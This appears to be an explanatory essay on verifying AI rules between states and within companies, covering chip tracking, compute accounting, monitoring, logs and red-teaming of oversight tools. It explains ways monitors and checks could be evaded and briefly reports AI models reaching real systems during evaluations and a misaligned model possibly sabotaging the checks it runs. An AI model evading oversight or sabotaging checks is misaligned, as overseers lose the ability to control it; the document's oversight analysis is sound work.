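Inspectors who are given access have to bring or borrow a measuring device, and both sides have reason to distrust it. The host fears that it will collect secret information, and the inspector fears that it will give false readings. Specialists call the host's assurance certification and the inspector's authentication, and satisfying one tends to undermine the other. If the host examines the device alone before use, the inspector can no longer be sure what it does, and if the inspector takes it home afterwards, the host can't be sure what it has stored.

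States have reason to fear that inspections will be used for spying. In 1999 American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

Inspections under the INF Treaty revealed little about warhead design because they measured very little. At SS-25 bases, inspectors could count the neutrons coming through a missile's canister. The SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 carried three, so a rough count was enough to tell them apart.

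Inspectors checking that an object is a nuclear warhead cannot be shown a full radiation measurement, because it would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. An information barrier is a set of electronics that takes the full measurement and displays only a yes or no. It might show a green light if the object contains more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototypes between 1996 and 2002, but they have never been used on real warheads under a treaty.

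The barrier also hides what an inspector would normally use to notice a fault. A broken or rigged device can show a green light every time, so the inspector needs to test it on harmless objects for which both sides already know the right answer. Even a correct green light shows only that the object contains the right sort of plutonium. Inspectors could instead compare the object with the stored measurement of a reference warhead, but both sides would first have to agree that the reference warhead is genuine.

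When the two sides in an inspection distrust each other, the main remedy is to design the equipment together. Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier jointly in 2007, with Norway contributing the perspective of a country without nuclear weapons. They favoured simple parts that both could examine. The two sides can also build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

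Suppose the host builds ten devices and rigs some of them. The inspector picks one to use and one other to dismantle. The host's best plan is to rig five, which gives it a 28 per cent chance that the inspector uses a rigged device and dismantles a clean one. If the inspector dismantles five instead of one, the host does best by rigging a single device, and its chance falls to 10 per cent. Building more devices lowers that chance further.

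This works only if the inspector can recognise a rigged device, which is why the simple parts matter. The host must keep any device that has measured a warhead, so the inspector can take apart only devices that were never used on one.

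## Checking AI rules between states

If rival states agreed on rules for AI, inspectors would have to find the AI chips and work out what they had been used for, without learning the secrets of the models that ran on them. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but an AI chip looks the same whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. One possible rule would require a state to test its most advanced models for how much they help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any serious risk before releasing a model widely. Each state would declare its large computing clusters and what it used them for, and the overseer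 would check the declaration.

Suppose a state declares a cluster of 20,000 chips and says it used them all spring to train a translation model. The overseer has to check whether the chips really trained that model and whether the model passes the agreed tests. It also has to check for undeclared computing, either on the same chips or on another cluster that the state didn't declare.

A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever kind of violation is hardest to catch. If the overseer would catch the first three kinds 95 per cent of the time but a hidden cluster only 20 per cent of the time, the overall chance of catching a cheating state is roughly 20 per cent. Iraq's weapons work, for example, went undetected because the inspectors' measurements covered only declared buildings.

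### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. The table lists what each layer would offer and what was missing when they wrote in July 2025.

| Layer | What the overseer would learn | Whom the overseer must trust | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and model each chip ran | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Chips that would withstand a state; a way to recognise disguised work |
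| Network taps | What data passed between chips | Whoever makes and guards the taps | Taps for the fastest connections; a way to show that the traffic came only from declared work |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | Whoever makes the sensors and runs the computers that analyse the readings | A precise way to infer the amount of computing; tests that expose every false declaration |
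| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Employees with knowledge of a violation | Evidence of how well they work against a state |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | The interviewers' ability to notice lies | The same |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepted messages reveal | The agency that collected it | The same |

Chip features offer the most detail. Ordinary attestation identifies the software a machine has loaded, while these chips would sign a certificate for every job they ran. But the state under inspection would own the chips, and might also control the company that made them. Some flaws in a finished chip can't be fixed. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips would cost $120 billion, and think replacement on that scale might be necessary.

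One alternative, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), puts the security in a second processor attached to the AI chip. This processor could confirm that the chip had followed an agreed rule, or stop it from breaking one, and a sealed enclosure would disable the device if anyone opened it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

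Rival states would still have to trust the second processor. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study for the British government's research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) would prefer the states to design at least the enclosure together and justify each choice to one another. If the states can't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different results. Each side could also supply an enclosure, with one placed inside the other.

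Inspectors would test perhaps one finished device in 1,000, which would protect much better against secret training than against theft of a protected model. If a state tampered with 10,000 devices for a secret training run, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it tampered with 1,000, the chance would be 63 per cent. But a state may need to tamper with only one device to copy a protected model out of the system, and the chance of sampling that device is 0.1 per cent.

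Network taps have advanced since 2025. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which the overseer records a hash and a time for all traffic into and out of a data centre. The state must later show, on request, that its declared work matches those hashes. The overseer can thus detect later changes to the state's record without keeping a readable copy of the traffic. The method does not cover clusters the state never declared. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues say these would require changing some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

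The last three layers rely on large projects being hard to keep secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Anyone on a project that size might talk, but a state can watch employees' phones and block their messages. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the overseer guards. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that a whistleblower's would not stand out. Employees could check the official declaration against what they knew, using a screen that neither side's representatives could see.

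Interviews might also expose people who did not intend to talk. Intelligence agencies don't need the other state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But a third country may have to trust an intelligence agency's account of what it found, and vague intelligence proved a poor substitute for inspections before the Iraq war.

A state could weaken all three by confining the secret to a few loyal, closely watched people. It will need fewer such people as AI takes over more of the research.

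### An account for computing power

The sensors would support a calculation much like the stocktaking at a nuclear plant. The overseer works out how much computing the chips could have done and subtracts what the declared work required:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours in use − declared operations / (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that it reaches when doing useful work. It is never 100 per cent, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

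Suppose a state runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours, and each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second. The state declares a training run of 3.4 × 10^25 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, that run would take 23.6 million chip-hours, which accounts for nearly all the time available. But if the state's engineers actually reached 50 per cent, the run needed only 18.9 million. The other 5.1 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 2,100 chips running for the whole period, could be used for about 9 × 10^24 operations of secret work. In a cluster ten times as large, the secret work could nearly reach the 10^26 operations at which California's law begins to apply.

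The overseer could assume 50 per cent utilisation to be safe. An honest state that managed only 40 per cent would then appear to be hiding 5.1 million chip-hours, and the overseer could not tell it from a cheating one. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation that similar projects achieve and helping honest operators reach it. They acknowledge that this means giving technology to a rival.

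Power readings could narrow the gap, although the same reading may fit several kinds of work. Weather also has a small effect on chips' output. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, output varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. In the example, 2 per cent is 480,000 chip-hours.

The account is also worthless if the declared run never happened. The overseer can check by repeating random stretches of the run on separate computers and comparing the results with snapshots the state saved. A large false declaration would contain many false stretches, so a modest sample has a good chance of including one. Recognising a false stretch is harder, because researchers have tried their proposed tests for known fakes in only a few experiments and cannot rule out new kinds.

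Both sides would have to trust the computers that repeat the work. Baker and colleagues propose a building where the overseer supplies and runs the machines while the inspected state controls everything that leaves it. Even if neither side cheats, reruns may not match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. For models already in use, whole-number arithmetic would remove most of this variation.

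Some proposals would avoid much of the accounting by making forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each set and very slow connections to anything outside it. Each set could still run models to answer users' questions, but the sets could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would need to see the cables but would not need access to the code. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes limits of this kind.

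### Chips outside the account

Hidden clusters are to AI inspectors what undeclared buildings were to inspectors in Iraq. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could find them by looking for data centres. A site with 5,000 H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, but around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so one more site of this size would not stand out. Developers are also learning to train one model across distant sites. A state could spread 100,000 chips over 20 such sites, and could easily afford to do so if it made training 30 per cent more expensive.

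*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide a computing cluster on the seabed but could much more easily hide it in a building that looked like ordinary industry.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 plants need monitoring, and most data centres contain few or no AI chips, so inspectors would intrude on fewer unrelated businesses.

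American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, offer a partial test of this approach. On 3 December 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the controls.

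Nobody has published a reliable total of the restricted chips reaching China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says the true figures are almost certainly higher.

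The largest uncertainty is where Megaspeed's chips went. The Singapore company imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025, about 300 times the value of the sales and shipments C4ADS documented, so the true scale of diversion depends heavily on the answer. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed reportedly went on NVIDIA's internal "do not sell" list in June 2025 but kept receiving chips from other NVIDIA customers. In a written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and promised to keep investigating.

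Smuggling can also begin at the factory. China's Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

In these cases, a country evaded controls it had never accepted, so they don't predict how it would treat an agreement it had signed. But they mean that an agreement signed now would start without a reliable count of the chips the country already has. Inspectors could account for every chip acquired later and still miss a cluster made of chips that disappeared in 2024.

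### Asking a chip where it is

Several American proposals would have chips report their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a signal, and the chip returns a signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip at most 1,500 km away, which rules out Beijing and Shanghai. Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, and the method doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or its data, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

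The location check has the same weakness as attestation. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location. A chip that stops responding may be in China or may just be switched off, so someone has to go and look.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET at Georgetown University, recommends combining these signals with physical inspections. According to the study, the system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible cost, but people have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. The study also recommends that an independent body run the servers, because a chipmaker would have a conflict of interest.

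NVIDIA runs its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. On 1 December it said that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing would have to use the tool so that the US Commerce Department can audit where the chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This should expose careless record-keeping and some resellers, but it leaves NVIDIA in charge of evidence about its own customers.

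Congress was considering a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would make location checks compulsory. In March the chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026)). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

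US authorities have also used a cruder method, secretly putting tracking devices in some suspicious AI chip shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*.

Checking a chip's location is not enough, because a customer in China can use a chip in Malaysia. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and for what. A US rule of 16 November bars China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy, and requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. McGuire welcomes the rule but says more is needed.

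### Limits on what the overseer can do

A tap that lets a rival check a data centre could also let the rival spy on it or damage it. Baker and colleagues propose remedies similar to those for warhead inspections: simple shared designs, random samples to take apart, and an output that may be only "pass" or "fail". The host could also keep the devices off the internet. Whistleblowers and interviewers would keep to agreed questions, so that a visit about treaty violations couldn't be used to collect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors, which governments could easily abuse.

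An enemy can also use a state's declaration to choose targets, as Iran's experience suggests. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But those two countries could deter an attack, and a weaker state might reasonably refuse to make such a declaration.

Locks are more dangerous than sensors because, if chips stop working without a regular licence, whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action, or let the overseer see every licence but not veto any. Aarne and Petrie would not let one bloc alone design the processor that governs the other's chips, since a deliberate flaw might let that bloc restrict them later. The Chip Security Act, as written, avoids this problem. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*,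 a defence of the bill by a group that supports it, reports that the bill's text forbids reading it as requiring a kill switch.

The easiest way to protect against abuse is to check only very large clusters and leave small companies and home computers alone. This works as long as small amounts of computing are not dangerous.

### Whether six layers would be enough

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in these checks. They found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they identified, although many still need years of research. Evading one layer of checks also makes others more useful, because a state that tampers with chips needs engineers and technicians, any of whom might reveal it. Even a temporary agreement could be worthwhile if it let governments understand the newest models before everyone had them, because they would have time to prepare defences.

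Six layers catch more violations if they fail independently. If they did, and each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the six together would catch it 98 per cent of the time. If keeping the secret within a small loyal group would defeat all three layers that rely on people, those three would count as one, and the chance of detection would fall to 94 per cent. If a single weakness would also defeat all three technical layers, the chance would fall to 75 per cent.

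Today's technical layers would probably not offer even those odds against a state, and Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around them until the research is done. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as ready for use, though they take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. They think states could verify many agreements even at short notice, if governments wanted it enough to let inspectors in.

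Scher and Thiergart are much less hopeful about an agreement that comes after AI has become as capable as human experts. The strongest attacker RAND considers has 1,000 people, and a state with such AI might have the equivalent of 100,000. That state might break the cryptography behind the certificates or find a way to make chips outside the monitored factories. The overseer could use AI too, but could not quickly replace millions of chips, and a misaligned model might sabotage the checks it was supposed to run. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design mechanisms now that would withstand superintelligent AI.

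Part of that warning already looks less speculative. McGuire reports that the day before Huang's hearing, the US National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI. Research on verification has received little funding. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for flexHEGs in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware later.

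Even without such AI, inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller computing clusters. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by two-thirds each year, whereas the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as significant will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. States that only want to watch the most advanced models can keep a high threshold, because the largest clusters will probably still produce them. To keep a particular capability from spreading, however, states would have to lower a limit of 100,000 chips to about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three. By then, inspectors would be looking for clusters smaller than the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart think a state could already hide.

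## What to add at each tier, worked through one case

In this hypothetical case, an AI developer promises that nobody inside or outside the company will use a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations until it has passed tests for dangerous capabilities. A regulator relies on the promise. The developer owns 100,000 AI chips and already has all four tools. A monitor reads the sessions of the models that staff use, and a log records every training run, test result and model start. Attestation identifies the software and weights that each server loads. The company's own safety team runs the tests.

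Real developers have taken some of these steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards that change by stage, from sandboxes during research to alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment. But a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes complains that a second safety framework, which Anthropic wrote for compliance, has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends it as necessary for flexibility.

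Internal use matters because the public may never see a company's strongest model. Anthropic has no plans to release an internal model it calls "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than its leading Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The promise can fail in three ways. The company may have a model above the limit without the regulator knowing, the tests may miss a dangerous capability, or somebody may use a model before it passes. Good evidence on two of these doesn't make up for poor evidence on the third.

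### Honest error

If everyone at the company is honest, the existing tools are quite useful. Suppose a technician starts an untested model by mistake. Attestation should show that its weights are not on the approved list, the monitor may notice the sessions, and the log lets an investigator work out who used the model and for how long. The regulator can conclude that the company has probably kept its promise on the servers the tools cover.

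The assumption that classifiers cover everything is the one most likely to fail. Anthropic's bioweapon classifier was off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, and 133 million chats took place there without it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report.

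*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the AI Assurance Levels, calls a similar mistake "portfolio blindness". Auditors examine the best-known model and miss a riskier one elsewhere, such as a research version or a preview for a partner. The remedy is to audit the company as a whole. At AAL-2, auditors can compare the company's list of models with its records of how it allocated computing power. This takes months, costs $1 million or more, and requires the company to let auditors read internal documents and interview staff.

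Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had reached real systems, and found three. In August, while assembling files for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

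Even with full coverage, the regulator can't claim that a model that passed is safe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as a way to measure known risks. In July, limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The invented rule would have allowed that use if the model had passed the earlier tests.

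The rule also leaves out training and testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations too, so a developer could keep the promise and still have accidents like these. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says that making these documents as rigorous as those in aviation is still an aspiration.

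### An insider

Now suppose a research manager with a deadline wants to use the new model before its tests finish, and persuades an administrator to help. The regulator can no longer assume that the people who run the tools want them to work. If that administrator controls the monitor, the log and the approved list, the regulator can learn almost nothing from a clean record about what the two of them did.

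The published remedies are separate administrators for each tool, a copy of the log's latest root held outside the company, and a second person's approval before a model is added to the approved list. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by allowing servers that hold the most sensitive weights to run only code that has been tested and signed.

The main burden of these measures is time rather than equipment. If researchers want to start 40 new versions a week and a second person needs 15 minutes to check each one, the checks take ten hours a week. The delay may matter more, since a request made on Friday evening could wait until Monday. Staff also have to accept closer monitoring of their work.

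With these measures, the regulator can say that it would be hard for one employee acting alone to use an untested model on the protected servers without somebody else finding out. It can't say the same about an executive who gives orders to both approvers, or about servers outside the protected group.

### The company

The company itself may want to break the promise, because a few weeks' early use of a better model could put its research ahead of a competitor's. It also owns every tool. The existing evidence shows that the company's records agree with each other and that nobody has changed them since an outside witness received the root, but the regulator can't assume that the company wants the records to be complete.

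The closest published remedy is an AAL-3 audit, which takes several years and costs several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues say such an audit could conclude, for example, that an account of the company's computing power shows no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

That conclusion covers only part of the promise. Suppose the auditors can account for 98 per cent of the company's computing, leaving the equivalent of 2,000 chips unexplained. At 10^15 operations a second and 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need about four years to train one model at the limit, so the auditors can reasonably rule out a secret training run. But if a finished model runs on 16 chips, the same 2,000 chips could run 125 copies of it, so the audit is far too imprecise to rule out secret internal use.

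To learn about early use, auditors need to hear from the people who would use the model. At Anthropic, six METR researchers have nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

OpenAI's version looks weaker for this purpose. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations would assess its models and safeguards on site, under rules that include cooling-off periods and a way to settle disputes. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts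 Apollo Research, one of the assessors, its rules require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

If an engineer mentions in a message that the new model fixed a bug last night, the message would reveal a violation that no log contains. An assessor without access to messages won't see it, and an engineer who has to speak through the company may not mention the violation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Letting outsiders read staff messages is intrusive, though, because it exposes a lot that has nothing to do with the rule.

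Even after a full AAL-3 audit, the regulator can't rule out sophisticated deception. It can say it found no early use, but it shouldn't say there was none.

### A state

Two rival states might adopt the same rule for all the developers on their territory. Each would have to verify that the other complies, even though the other's government can order a company to keep quiet or have the model run in a building foreigners may not enter. Logs and test results that the other state supplies are only its own claims, and attestation from hardware it owns adds little.

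Baker and colleagues' six layers could eventually restore much of the assurance about large training projects. They would require years of research, possibly replacing millions of chips, and allowing a rival's devices inside the data centres. Several small violations can also add up to a large one. If a state may leave up to 1,000 chips unexplained at its declared sites and another check misses hidden sites of up to 1,000 chips, the state could have nearly 2,000 chips unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each limit at half the total the agreement can tolerate.

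The layers are much less help with the words "even internally", because they are meant for very large projects. Baker and colleagues think sensors would probably miss small-scale use of an advanced model, because it could fall within the margin of error. They also think whistleblowers and interviews would be unreliable, because so few people need to know about such use. Chip features and network taps might reveal it, but neither is ready to withstand a state.

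The table gives what each tool supports at each tier, followed by the main published addition.

| Tool | Honest error | Insider | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Catches much accidental use; add missing platforms | Sound if others set the rules; add separate administrators | Covers what the firm chose to watch; add outsiders' test cases | No assurance alone; add jointly vetted network taps, not yet ready |
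| Logs | Good for tracing mistakes; add a check against computing records | Old entries sound if the root is elsewhere; add an outside witness | Unaltered but perhaps incomplete; add compute accounting and interviews | The state's own account; add reruns of declared training |
| Attestation | Catches wrong versions; add weights and settings to the measurement | Good against remote tampering; add a second approval for the list | Weak on servers the firm can open; add guards it doesn't employ | No assurance alone; add jointly designed hardware, not yet ready |
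| Tests | Reveal many abilities, not all; add outside testers | Sound if nobody swapped the model; add a check that tested and used models match | Results may be selective; add tests that outsiders choose and run | Cover only the models shown; add tests on jointly secured computers |

### When checks share a weakness

The additions in one column should reinforce each other, but they do so less if they can fail together. Suppose three checks each catch 70 per cent of violations. If they fail independently, all three will miss only 2.7 per cent of violations (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If one compromise disables two of them, the remaining check will miss 30 per cent.

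The regulator may not know whether such a compromise has happened. If its probability is q, the overall chance of a miss is

0.027 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q.

When q is 10 per cent, the result is 5.4 per cent, twice the figure for independent checks. That average is reasonable for accidents. But an adversary who can cause the compromise will do so, which makes q equal to 1, so the regulator should then use the 30 per cent figure.

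The same arithmetic helps in choosing a fourth check. If it also catches 70 per cent but the same compromise would disable it, the chance of a miss after the compromise is still 30 per cent. If it would survive, the chance falls to 9 per cent. A mediocre check under separate control can therefore be more useful than an excellent one under the same administrator as the others.

To find shared weaknesses, the regulator can list what each tool depends on. For the invented company, the list might look like this.

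| Tool | Administrator | Vendor | AI model | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Infrastructure team | In-house | The company's own | Main cluster |
| Log | Infrastructure team | Cloud provider | None | Main cluster |
| Attestation | Security team | Chipmaker | None | Separate server |
| Tests | Safety team | Outside test-builder | The company's own, for grading | Main cluster |

Any name that appears twice in a column is a possible shared weakness. The infrastructure team could disable both the monitor and the log, and an intruder who took over the main cluster could reach everything except attestation. A blind spot in the company's model could affect both the monitor and test grading. Moving the log to another host with its own administrator would separate it from the monitor, but the monitor and the tests would still share the main cluster. If the company itself is the threat, the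 whole administrator column counts as one entry, because every team answers to the same chief executive.

Real arrangements have similar overlaps. The four evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached real systems shared a vendor, because one outside partner built them all. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, so one Claude model was checking the work of others. Reading 9.2 million transcripts by hand would have been impractical, but a different developer's model could have reviewed a sample.

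OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring, from probes to an automated investigation, followed by human response. These layers may well fail in different ways when an agent misbehaves, but a regulator that doubts OpenAI should count them as one check, because OpenAI runs them all.

### Testing the arrangement

A list of dependencies reflects what people believe about their systems, and those beliefs may be wrong. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a system. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues want red teams to attack the verification tools as well as the AI models.

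For the invented rule, an authorised team could try to start a harmless stand-in that the company's records list as an untested model. The company and the regulator would agree in writing on what the team may touch and who can stop the exercise. AISI's agents took action against real people during a test in August, so the team should confirm that the exercise can't reach external systems.

If the checks catch all 20 attempts, the regulator can say with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than 14 per cent of attempts like those. The regulator would need about 110 attempts without a miss to support the 2.7 per cent figure. The team should then repeat the exercise with the infrastructure administrator's help. If the administrator disables two of the three checks and the remaining one works as claimed, about six of the next 20 attempts should succeed. If many more do, the checks share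 a weakness that the list left out.

An exercise that the company schedules is good evidence of how well oversight holds up against error and insiders, but weaker evidence of how well it holds up against the company itself, which can put its best people on duty that week. An outside overseer should therefore choose the date and the attempts. Between states, the technical layers have to exist before anyone can test them, and Baker and colleagues list red-teaming among the work still to do.

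### Lowering a claim after an incident

Anthropic set a useful precedent after it found the gap in its bioweapon filters. It raised its already published rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, it also said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of the same kind existed. An outside tip in April had exposed another failure on the same platforms.

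If a company only repairs the fault, its earlier claims still depend on an assumption it knows was false. Those claims should lapse, as an AAL certificate would when its stated conditions change.

Suppose the invented company discovers in June that one group of servers stopped sending entries to the log in January. The regulator should withdraw its claim about those servers from January onwards. If a faulty update was the cause, claims about the other servers can stand once somebody has checked those servers for the same fault. If nobody can explain the gap, the regulator should also lower its insider-tier claim wherever the same administrator had access. If managers knew in March and kept quiet, it should withdraw every claim that depends on the company's word. A new exercise or audit might restore these claims, but repairing the servers alone would not.

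Sometimes an incident shows that the test itself was inadequate. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI said in August that its original safety framework, mostly written in December 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. A model that passed an outdated test should have to pass the new one before anyone continues to use it.

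Many incidents are ambiguous, particularly between states. For these, Baker and colleagues list responses in order of severity. The overseer can ask for an explanation, investigate one site or demand a more intrusive check there. If doubts remain, it can ask for a temporary shutdown of the computing cluster or impose a partial penalty. While it waits for an answer, it should publish the lower claim.

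### When no assurance is available

Say the regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the company is using untested models, and then receives a clean quarterly report. An honest company would produce a clean report 95 per cent of the time, allowing for false alarms. A cheating company that controls the evidence would manage it 90 per cent of the time. The probability of cheating falls only to

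(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 19 per cent.

If outsiders ran checks that would catch a cheating company 70 per cent of the time, a clean report would lower the probability that the company is cheating to about 7 per cent. When a violator could produce the same evidence as an honest party, the regulator should say that no assurance is available. "We found no violations" would be true, but readers would take it as evidence of compliance.

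One alternative is a narrower promise that the company will complete its tests before releasing a model to the public. The regulator can check this fairly easily, because anyone can see the release date and an outside witness can date the test results. For internal use, the regulator may have to rely on employees willing to report violations and on penalties large enough to deter the company.

States can also limit their promise to testing models before large-scale deployment, which involves far more chips and people than a small internal trial. Baker and colleagues expect that as chips and training methods improve, no agreement could prevent violations indefinitely, so countries will eventually need defences against what the models can do. Until someone can check internal use, a government that would suffer badly from a broken promise should prepare those defences as if its rival were already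 using an untested model.
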